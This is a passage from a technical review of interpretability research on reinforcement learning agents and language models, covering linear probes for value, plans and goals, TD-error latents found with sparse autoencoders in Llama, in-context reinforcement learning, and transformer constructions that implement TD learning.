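A linear probe on the averaged activations could estimate the value by counting the squares on the agent's route. Other probes on the same agent show that the activations at each square encode whether the agent will step there. If reading along one direction gives 1 for squares on the route and 0 for all others, then reading the board's average activations along that direction gives the number of squares on the route divided by 100. This would explain why averaging loses so little, even though it discards all positions. The count is only a rough guide to the value, because the agent may cross a square twice and because $V$ is not exactly linear in $T$.

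A single square's part of the plan shows whether the agent will visit that square, but not how long the route is. The single-square probes still reach 0.79 in one layer, perhaps because the network also pools its activations over the whole board and feeds the result back to every square.

The linear probe may have computed the value from other variables, a concern usually raised about non-linear probes, because the computation here is mostly addition. To test this, one could decode the planned route and then predict the value from the decoded route alone. If that worked equally well, there would be no reason to think that the recurrent layers encode value separately from the plan. An untrained-network control would also be useful, since the board itself shows how many boxes are still off their targets.

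### Planned moves

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses linear probes to decode the plan itself from another agent with the same architecture. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can predict "never", which is correct for most squares.

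The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it predicts that class. The scores are averaged equally over the five classes, so the common "never" class counts no more than each direction. The baseline probes are also linear but take the board as input instead of the activations.

| Target | Squares read | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
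|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Letting the probes read neighbouring squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but improves the probes on activations much less. Enlarging the patch to 25 or 49 squares adds little further improvement. The network therefore seems to store the plan for each square at that square. The larger probes are still linear, so this comparison does not test whether a non-linear probe would do better.

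Another experiment tested whether the agent encodes its plan as a sequence of actions. Linear probes trained on a layer's activations at all squares to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline. Linear probes can thus decode the plan by location, but can hardly decode it by time step.

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short path, and its vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar length. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. This worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with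 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary hard levels, where a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. They adjusted the activations just enough to bring the probe's output to a chosen number, then checked whether the agent's next action changed accordingly. In the "best case", an intervention counts as successful if at least one alternative works without obviously trapping a box. All figures are percentages.

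| Target | F1 | Changed the action, average | Changed the action, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent's direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, but interventions based on the next-box probe have less effect, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the network uses the information it decodes.

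Intervening on the agent's planned direction had a strong effect in the handcrafted levels and a weak one here. The two studies used different levels and different interventions. The first study blocked the whole short path, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, and they note that the other squares still contain the old plan. They also suggest that the agent relies mainly on the planned box moves and uses its own planned direction as a secondary guide.

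It is less clear whether either agent compares plans by their value. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* shows examples in which the agent starts with an obvious but bad plan and then replaces it. In some levels, an early push can block a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent needed no extra steps of computation to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three when it was 14 squares long. The researchers interpret this as a search that extends plans and evaluates them.

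Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the values of competing plans in the output of the single-square probes and found no sign of them. They conclude, with low confidence, that their agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. An agent could instead extend and repair a single plan, which would let it improve the plan with extra time without comparing values.

### A policy network's own estimate

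In some agents the critic and the policy are separate networks. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, a post on the LessWrong forum by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, investigates whether the policy network has its own value estimate. They trained agents with PPO to play Pong against each other and looked for a value estimate using contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels.

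The method relies on the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. If $s$ and $\bar{s}$ are the same moment from the two players' points of view, the values must satisfy

$$v(\bar{s}) = -v(s)$$

The researchers trained a probe to satisfy this equation, with an added loss term to discourage it from outputting zero everywhere. They had some success in the late layers of the critic. In early layers and in the policy network, the probe instead tended to detect which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.

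These features satisfy the equation as well as value does. Let $x$ be the ball's distance from the centre line, positive on the player's own side and negative on the opponent's. Swapping the players changes the sign of $x$, so a probe that reads $x$ satisfies the equation exactly. The extra loss term does not rule out this probe, because $x$ is usually far from zero.

Dumas and colleagues did find value in the policy network with supervised probes, but the probes' labels came from the critic, a separate network. The result therefore shows only that the policy network's activations contain enough information to predict the critic's output, and the positions and movements of the ball and paddles might be enough for that. Dumas and colleagues did not measure the probes' accuracy. The critic also estimated value poorly, rating the players about even until the ball had passed one of them.

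In the comments, the researchers propose a method for single-player games. It would fit probes to the policy network's activations, for the original policy and for several noisy versions of it. Some loss terms would push the probe's output towards the actual returns (the discounted rewards that followed each state), or make it satisfy the Bellman equation with the true rewards. Another term needs no rewards and only requires the original policy to have higher values than the noisy ones. This term would be too weak by itself, because a probe could satisfy it by adding a larger constant to its values for the original policy.

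A commenter objected that using the true reward feels like "cheating". The commenter suggested studying how a feature affects the agent's behaviour instead, but added that this makes it difficult to separate what actually happens from what the agent "thought" would happen. In the corridor, a probe trained on true returns would fail if someone removed the reward at position 3 after training the agent. The agent would still move right, and any value estimate in its activations would still double from one position to the next. But every return would be zero, so the probe would learn to predict zero and miss the estimate.

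The opposite error is also possible, because a probe trained on the original returns would recover $V$ from any four linearly independent codes, even if the network had no value estimate. To find the agent's own estimate, researchers therefore need states where that estimate is likely to be wrong. The same commenter had suggested artificial Pong positions in which the paddle misses the ball by a growing distance, to see whether the probe responds as an expected reward should.

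### Value in language models

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used a linear regression to predict a language model's chance of success. Nothing in the model's architecture requires it to estimate this chance, since it outputs probabilities for the next token. The regression's inputs were the model's activations, averaged over the last tokens of the prompt and over the last tokens of its written reasoning, and the average entropy of its token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model was as it wrote.

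For each prompt, the researchers sampled several answers and gave each a score of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. The regression took one answer as input and predicted the average score of the others, so it could not succeed merely by detecting whether that answer was correct.

Averaging also makes the labels less noisy. Suppose a model's chance of success is 0.25 on half of the prompts and 0.75 on the other half. These values have a variance of 0.0625, but the score of a single answer has a variance of 0.25. Even a perfect estimate of the value would have an R-squared of only 0.25 against single scores, but it would have an R-squared of 0.73 against the average score of eight answers to the same prompt.

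On held-out prompts, the regression was competitive with a separate critic as large as the model, and often more accurate. The test covered four models, from 1.5 billion to 120 billion weights, and tasks in mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. Choi and colleagues then used the regression in place of a critic when training language models. They point out that the regression had richer inputs than the critic, namely a finished attempt and the entropy. The comparison therefore does not show that the prompt's activations alone encode value more accurately than a critic estimates it. Some of the accuracy may also come from recognising difficult kinds of question, and a baseline that reads only the text could measure how much.

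The regression estimates only the value of the prompt. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to estimate value at every token of the answer. They used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next one and the last towards the final score. The probe has a hidden layer, so its success does not show that the encoding is linear. Before the model had written anything, the probe predicted success only moderately well, but it lost little accuracy when the researchers removed all but 1 per cent of its inputs.

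They then set the selected 1 per cent of activations to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-weight model. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer, while zeroing random activations left it between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent. They also tested factual recall in one layer, where zeroing the selected activations raised accuracy by 3.6 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 3.0 on another.

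These results suggest that the selected activations matter for reasoning, but not that they encode value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may overlap with unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt the network whatever they encode. Consistent with this possibility, one of their comparisons found that Wanda, a selection method that takes activation size into account but uses no information about reward, lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent in one layer.

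### Recovering reward from value

A network that encodes value may also allow a probe to recover the reward. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the Bellman equation becomes $V(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state and $r(s)$ is the reward for the policy's action in $s$. Rearranging gives

$$r(s) = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

For the corridor agent that always moves right, this recovers every reward correctly:

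| Position | $V(s)$ | $V(s')$ | $V(s) - 0.5\,V(s')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 (episode over) | 1 |

If the codes for a state $s$ and its successor $s'$ both encode $V$ linearly, a linear probe reading both codes can recover the reward as $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$, even if the network does not encode the reward separately. The best linear probe for the reward from $V(s)$ alone has an R-squared of 0.84.

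In a transformer or recurrent network, the activations at a single step may encode both values, because these networks carry information forward from earlier steps. A successful reward probe could therefore be subtracting one value from the other. The same applies to Xu and colleagues' second probe, which predicts how much the chance of success changed over the last paragraph of reasoning.

If transitions are random, the formula holds only on average. In the corridor where a step right succeeds with probability 0.5, position 2 has a value of 1/3. The formula gives $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$ after a successful step and $1/3 - 1/6 = 1/6$ after a failed one. Neither result equals the true reward of zero, but their average does.

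Small errors in the values can also hide small rewards. Suppose the values in Sokoban have a standard deviation of 3 and a probe predicts them with an R-squared of 0.99, so its typical error is 0.3. If the errors at successive steps are independent, the recovered reward has a typical error of about 0.42, over four times the penalty for a step. The reward of 10 for solving the level would still be obvious.

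### Different rewards for the same behaviour

An agent's behaviour contains less information about the reward than its values do. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change the reward without changing which policies are optimal, now called potential-based shaping. One chooses any function of the state, $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, sets it to zero after the end of an episode, and uses the new reward

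$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the added terms almost all cancel. The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the discounted $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

(If episodes can last for ever, this requires $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential.) Every policy's values therefore fall by the same amount in each state:

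$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Since $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, the best action stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best action for some choice of transitions and original rewards.

In the corridor, we can use the values of the always-right policy as the potential. The new rewards are:

| Position | Reward for right | Reward for left | New value |
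|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original corridor rewards the agent at position 3, while the new one only penalises steps to the left. An agent that always moves right is optimal in both, so nobody could tell from its behaviour which reward it was trained on. A perfect critic's output would differ between the two, doubling at each position in the original corridor and staying at zero everywhere in the new one.

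The problem remains when the agent's choices are partly random and we know their exact probabilities. Xu and colleagues describe an idealised policy that balances reward against randomness and satisfies

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness and $V$ and $Q$ include a bonus for it. Xu and colleagues use this relation to motivate their search for value in language models. But shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both $Q$ and $V$, so it leaves every probability unchanged. The policy's output reveals how much better one action is than another, not how good the state is. A policy network may still compute value on the way to its output, but the output does not require it.

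### Probes for rewards and goals

A reward probe can also succeed on a network that never received any rewards. In *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained image encoders on 26 Atari games. The basic version learned from screen images alone, by predicting the codes of later images. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict whether a reward had occurred in a given state.

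The classifier's average F1 score, used to compare training methods, is a sensible measure of how much useful information the codes contain, but it cannot show that a network encodes a reward function. The codes were trained without rewards, so they can represent only what is on the screen, and rewards in Atari games often coincide with visible events, such as a ball hitting a brick. The labels also record only whether a reward occurred, not its size.

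A goal can be easier to identify than a reward because it often affects many actions in a row. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the actions and observations of agents that visit coloured cells in a set order. The agents move on a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. Each task is a series of subgoals, and each subgoal is a particular pair of colours. The training data contain neither the subgoals nor any rewards, so a model has to infer the current subgoal from where the agent goes.

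Linear probes on a six-layer transformer identified which of four subgoals the agent was pursuing about 30 per cent of the time in the early layers and about 50 per cent from roughly the middle onwards. Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The probes became more confident in the correct subgoal as the agent moved towards it. Some errors are unavoidable, because the first few moves after a subgoal begins may be compatible with several subgoals. It would therefore be better to compare the probes' accuracy with that of an ideal observer given the same history than with 100 per cent.

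In the main experiment, subgoals remained decodable up to the last layer. In a separate analysis, decoding accuracy dropped near the output, but only in models trained for more than 100,000 steps. A plausible reason is that the last layers prepare a prediction of the next action and observation, and many subgoals can lead to the same next step. A researcher who probed only the last layer of a well-trained model could underestimate how well the model represents goals.

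Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could control the model through its activations $e$ at one layer. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix $U$ that changes the activations by

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

while the model's own weights stayed fixed. Switching between these matrices in the right order made the model complete a task with six subgoals, although its training tasks had only three. This worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoals were also linearly decodable in later layers. By then, the network may already have translated the subgoal into a next action, so that changing the subgoal has less effect.

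These probes decode the subgoals of the agents that produced the data. The transformer only has to predict what those agents do, so an accurate probe shows that the transformer has inferred their goals, not that it has goals of its own.

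## Environments inferred from the context

Kobayashi and colleagues changed the subgoals from one sequence to the next, while in-context reinforcement learning changes the environment itself. The prompt contains states, actions and rewards from an unfamiliar MDP, and the model must choose or predict the next action. Its weights stay fixed, so anything it infers about this MDP must be represented in its activations, as in the family of corridors.

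### Two ways to learn from a prompt

Suppose the prompt describes an agent that always moves right in the four-position corridor. A network could estimate $P$ by counting where each step led and $R$ by averaging the rewards, then solve the Bellman equation with these estimates. A single episode is enough to get all four values right.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not need $P$ at all. It keeps a value estimate for each state and corrects it after every step. If the agent earns $r$ in state $s$ and moves to $s'$, the correction is

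$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The error is positive when a step turns out better than the estimate predicted. Let all estimates start at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ as before. In the first episode, only the reward at position 3 produces an error. It equals 1 and raises $V(3)$ to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from position 2 to position 3 gives $\delta = 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.25$, which raises $V(2)$ to 0.125.

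| Strategy | Episodes seen | $V(0)$ | $V(1)$ | $V(2)$ | $V(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate $P$ and $R$, then plan | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| TD learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TD learning | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| TD learning | 3 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

If a model plans, a probe should be able to decode its estimates of $P$ and $R$, and these should change with the prompt. If it uses TD learning, a probe should be able to decode TD errors and value estimates, including estimates that are still too low in early episodes. Both strategies eventually reach the same values, so a probe trained on long prompts cannot distinguish them. Changing the reward would be more informative. If the next episode starts at position 3 and ends without reward, a planner that uses only the latest reward would lower every value at once, while TD learning would lower only $V(3)$.

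The contrast is less sharp for transformers, because each layer can go over the whole prompt again. Suppose a model averages the TD errors of all recorded visits to a state and adds the average to that state's value. With $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{r}$ for the observed transition frequencies and average rewards, the new values are

$$v_{\ell+1} = v_\ell + (\hat{r} + \gamma \hat{P} v_\ell - v_\ell) = \hat{r} + \gamma \hat{P} v_\ell$$

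This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the estimated environment. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) writes TD learning in this form. A model that replays its prompt ten times therefore gets the same values as one that computes the estimates $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{r}$ and applies the Bellman equation ten times. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to check whether the activations contain $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{r}$ explicitly and whether later layers use them.

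### TD errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. They compared its activations with an agent that uses Q-learning, a version of TD learning for action values:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

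They did not train probes for these errors. Instead, they trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers and each task. The autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a list of latents $z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$ and rebuilds the vector from them as $\tilde{h} = W_d z + b_d$. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h - \tilde{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert z \rVert_1^2$$

and the second term keeps most latents at zero. The labels play no part in this training. Only afterwards did the researchers look for latents that correlate with the TD error. Apart from the ReLU, each latent is a weighted sum of activations, so a close match would be evidence of a nearly linear encoding. A latent cannot be negative, however, and could represent a negative TD error only as a drop from some positive baseline.

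In the two-step task, Llama first chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earned nothing, and then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It earned clearly more than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama stayed near chance. A Q-learning agent predicted Llama's choices better than a "myopic" agent that ignores future rewards, with negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864 respectively (lower is better).

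The latent with the strongest correlation with the TD error was in layer 34 ($r = 0.58$), and a linear fit on it explains about a third of the variance in the TD error. When the researchers changed the rewards or the transitions halfway through a run, the latent jumped along with the TD error. Setting it to zero made Llama earn less reward and choose less like a Q-learning agent. Zeroing the latent with the lowest correlation in the same layer, as a control, did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD latent by −10 weakened the correlations with values and TD errors in later layers.

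For the second task, the researchers trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a goal in a 5×5 grid. Every step gave a reward of −1 except the last, which gave +1. Llama read the record of an agent's moves and rewards and predicted its next action. It predicted the same moves less well when the rewards in the prompt were random, so it used the rewards. This time several latents had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error (at least 56 per cent of the variance). Zeroing four of them, from layer 40 onwards, made Llama's predictions much worse, while zeroing the least correlated latents in the same layers had little effect.

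Those controls show that the damage does not come from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which affects both conditions equally. They are weaker evidence that the damage comes from losing the TD error, because the latent with the lowest correlation may rarely be active, in which case zeroing it would do little whatever it encodes. A better control would zero latents that are equally active but unrelated to the TD error.

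### What a selected correlation supports

A correlation of 0.58 is less impressive when it is the highest of many. In each layer, a few dozen latents varied at all, so there were perhaps 2,500 candidates. If none had any real connection to the TD error, the highest of $m$ correlations over $n$ independent samples would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

That is about 0.05 for the 6,000 choices in the two-step task. Even if the choices within a run were so similar that only the 100 runs counted as independent, it would be about 0.4. Chance alone therefore does not explain the result, though it would be safer to choose the latent on some runs and measure its correlation on others.

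A more serious concern is that the latent, like a linear probe, may only track something correlated with the TD error. In the corridor, the TD errors at position 3 over the first four episodes are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A latent that only counted down the episodes, falling by the same amount each time, would have a correlation of 0.96 with these errors. In Llama, the jumps after rewards or transitions change are evidence against a countdown, but a general signal of surprise would also jump.

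In the grid task, Q-learning agents generated the prompt. Their action values determined their moves, so a model that predicts the moves well is likely to encode something similar to those values, however it obtains them. Like the subgoals in Kobayashi and colleagues' work, these values belong to the agents that produced the data. The higher correlations in this task are therefore not stronger evidence that Llama itself learns by TD.

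A reviewer proposed a simpler mechanism, in which the model looks up what the agent did in the same state during its most rewarding episode. In the 5×5 grid, this rule makes almost the same predictions as Q-learning. Demircan and colleagues therefore added a 7×7 grid with a random starting position in each episode. There, Llama still learned to predict the agents' moves, while the look-up rule's predictions stayed near chance. Llama's latents also correlated more strongly with Q-values than with the rule's values.

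This rules out simple look-up but not planning. A model that estimates $P$ and $R$ from the prompt would also handle new starting positions, and neither of the two tasks with rewards includes such a planner as a comparison. The original two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed for people, separates TD learning from planning by making the first transition random. If a rare transition leads to a large reward, TD learning favours repeating the first choice, while a planner favours the other choice, which usually leads to the same place. Llama's version is deterministic, so it can't separate the two in this way. In the grid, the reference agent also averages its TD errors over the whole history, so its updates depend only on the recorded transitions and rewards, which a planner would also use.

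The published version of the study repeats most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, but does not report repeating the lesions. Both models did worse than Llama in the two-step task, but their correlations were similar and their grid results closely matched Llama's. There seems to be no published replication on newer models. Xu and colleagues describe "dopamine neurons" in language models that encode TD errors, but these errors concern the model's own chance of answering correctly, not an environment described in the prompt.

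### The successor representation

TD learning can also estimate where an agent will go, without any rewards. The successor representation is a matrix $M$ whose entry $M(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$. If $P$ here stands for the transition matrix under a fixed policy,

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

For the always-right policy in the corridor, the row for position 0 is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Multiplying this row by the rewards, 0, 0, 0 and 1, gives $V(0) = 0.125$. If a network's code for each state contains that state's row of $M$, the value is therefore linear in the code for any rewards that depend only on the state. With a known $\gamma$, $M$ and $P$ determine each other, so the two contain the same information in different forms. The TD error for a whole row is

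$$\delta = \mathbf{1}_{s} + \gamma M(s',:) - M(s,:)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_s$ is the one-hot vector for the current state.

In their third task, Demircan and colleagues gave Llama random walks on a graph with three communities of five nodes. Every node had four neighbours and was named with a random word that changed from run to run. After about 100 steps, Llama predicted the next node about as well as possible. Its accuracy averaged 24.3 per cent over the whole walk, and the maximum expected accuracy is 25 per cent because the walk picks one of four neighbours at random. From about layer 20, a linear classifier could also identify the nodes that connect one community to another. The researchers tested the classifier on runs with new names, so it could not have succeeded by memorising the words.

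Llama's best latents correlated at 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with the estimated transition matrix. The gap was larger for the errors, with correlations of 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for the surprise of each step under the estimated transition matrix. The researchers conclude that Llama learns the graph through TD learning.

The settings may also explain the difference. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each row of the fully learned matrix $M$ sums to 100. If the estimate starts at zero, about 27 visits to each node at a learning rate of 0.05 raise that sum to only about 1.3, so the entries are still growing when the walk ends. The rows of an estimated transition matrix sum to 1 throughout. A latent that only tracks how long the walk has lasted would therefore correlate better with the successor representation than with the transition matrix. Comparing the two matrices within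 short stretches of the walk would remove most of this advantage.

In layer 64, zeroing the autoencoder latent most correlated with the TD error lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent and distorted the communities in the next layer. No control latent is described for this experiment. Since 24.3 per cent is also the unmodified model's accuracy, some of the drop may come from replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

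### Do models use the graph?

*In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar map in Llama-3.1-8B, without comparing it to TD learning. The model read random walks on graphs whose nodes were ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird". One graph was a 4×4 grid. After about 1,000 words, the model gave about 90 per cent of its next-word probability to the current word's neighbours on the graph. When the researchers averaged a late layer's activations for each word and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation, the words formed a recognisable grid. They suggested that this reorganisation of the activations allows the model to predict the next word.

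The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activations of the next one. Induction heads then find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. In a random walk, those words are always neighbours of the current word, so the model can predict valid steps without a map of the environment.

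The post tested this by setting the outputs of attention heads to zero. The table gives the probability assigned to valid neighbours at the end of the walk, estimated from the post's curves.

| Heads removed | Probability on neighbours | Grid still visible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
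| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

With the induction heads removed, the grid is still there but the predictions are poor. The map is therefore not enough for good predictions. The post argues that it is a by-product of the previous-token heads. To show this, it gives each word a random vector and adds the average of its neighbours' vectors. If the rows of $E$ are the random vectors and $P$ is the transition matrix of the walk, the result is

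$$\tilde{E} = E + PE = (I + P)E$$

Averaging each word's random vector with its neighbours' vectors once makes the grid appear. The random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe could read the transition probabilities from the averaged vectors. In the model, however, a previous-token head adds only one neighbour at a time, so much of the averaging happens when the researcher combines the activations from many occurrences of a word.

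The factor $I + P$ also matches the first two terms of the successor representation almost exactly when $\gamma = 0.99$. Copying from the previous word can therefore produce codes that resemble the successor representation without any TD error. Demircan and colleagues ask whether induction heads could give rise to their latents but leave the question open. Removing the previous-token heads in their graph task would test this directly.

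The post describes its account as incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid appears only after many words. The toy example also adds the neighbour's vector unchanged, while real heads transform what they copy.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found evidence that models do more than copy. They gave a model walks that mixed two graphs over the same words. At intermediate mixtures, the activations encoded both graphs in perpendicular subspaces. Inserting late-layer activations from a run on one graph into another run transferred almost all of the preference for that graph. Adding the difference between the two graphs' activations also shifted the predictions in the expected direction, while control vectors of the same length or with shuffled labels did not. They conclude that the model probably infers the graph and copies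 recent transitions in parallel. The addition experiment shows that a linear direction can influence which graph the model follows, but it doesn't show that the model uses the layout of either graph to plan.

Models often fail to use what they encode when the task requires more than predicting the next step. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested open models on next-token prediction and on a new task that requires applying a structure defined in the prompt. The models struggled with both, even when their activations encoded the structure. The best closed reasoning models available at the time were also unreliable on the second task. So a successful probe for an environment described in the prompt is weak evidence that the model can use what it encodes to act in that environment.

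### TD learning built into a transformer

In Llama, researchers have to infer the algorithm from correlations and interventions. Theorists have taken the opposite route and written down weights that make a transformer carry out TD learning exactly. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the matrices of one such construction, by Jiuqi Wang and colleagues. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each token describes one transition by its features, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward:

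$$(\phi_i,\ \gamma\phi_{i+1},\ R_{i+1})$$

The value estimate is $w \cdot \phi$, and $w$ starts at zero. At that point, the TD error of each transition is simply its reward, so the last entry already holds the right number. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $\phi_i \cdot (\gamma\phi_{j+1} - \phi_j)$. Each layer multiplies the last entry of every token $i$ by this score and adds the total to the last entry of token $j$. Writing $\delta_i$ for the last entries, this has the same effect as the update

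$$w \leftarrow w + \sum_i \delta_i\,\phi_i$$

because afterwards the last entry of token $j$ is $R_{j+1} + \gamma\,w \cdot \phi_{j+1} - w \cdot \phi_j$ with the new $w$. One layer therefore performs one round of TD learning. A further token with the features of a query state accumulates $-w \cdot \phi$, which is minus its value.

In this network, a linear probe would recover the TD error exactly from a single activation at each transition, and the value from the query token. No token stores $w$, and $P$ is represented only by the list of transitions in the input.

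This construction evaluates a fixed policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the idea to SARSA, which learns action values from the actions the agent takes, and to actor-critic methods, which use the TD error to adjust both a value estimate and a policy. The network has one layer of linear attention. It receives $w$ as part of the prompt and outputs the updated $w$, which the agent uses to collect more experience. Here the activations contain the weights of the value function, not just the value of one state.

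Q-learning is harder because the model has to compare the possible next actions. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) adds a layer of ordinary softmax attention that averages the next actions' values, with more weight on higher ones. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings this average closer to the maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the better action gets a weight of 0.993 and the average is 0.997. But lower temperatures also slow training. In the worst case near the solution, the number of training steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature requires 32 times as many steps.

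### How much context the values need

Zhao and colleagues asked how much of the prompt a transformer must keep to reproduce TD learning for a fixed policy. They measure this by the number of context tokens, not by the length of an activation vector. Starting from zero, the first $L$ rounds of the update give values built from the vectors

$$\hat{r},\quad \gamma\hat{P}\hat{r},\quad (\gamma\hat{P})^2\hat{r},\quad \dots,\quad (\gamma\hat{P})^{L-1}\hat{r}$$

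After every round, the same matrix must map the running total of what the tokens hold to the values. Each round adds one vector from the list to the values, so the matrix must be able to produce every vector in the list. The minimum number of tokens is therefore the number of linearly independent vectors in the list, called the Krylov dimension.

In the corridor, the vectors point to positions 3, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, so four or more rounds need four tokens. If every state earns the same reward and the process never ends, every vector is a multiple of the first, and one token is enough however complicated $P$ is. So an exact linear encoding of every round of TD learning can leave out most of the transition structure. When there are fewer tokens than the minimum, the best possible error shrinks roughly as $\gamma^m$, where $m$ is the number of tokens. In one sampled task, a context accurate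 to 0.01 used 88.7 per cent less memory than the statistics that TD learning normally needs.

The result depends on reproducing every round. If only the final values had to be reproduced, a single token would be enough, because the decoding matrix could hold those values as its only column. Zhao and colleagues' network first computes $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{r}$ from the prompt and then compresses them, so a probe might find the transition probabilities in its early layers but not in its later ones.

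### What recovered weights show

Liang and Lai, and Mo and colleagues, also trained their transformers on small random MDPs. Both groups report that training recovered the structure of the constructed weights, and that the networks performed about as well as the intended algorithms on unseen MDPs. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a probe provides, because every weight has a known role. It shows that gradient descent can find weights that implement TD learning, not just that such weights exist.

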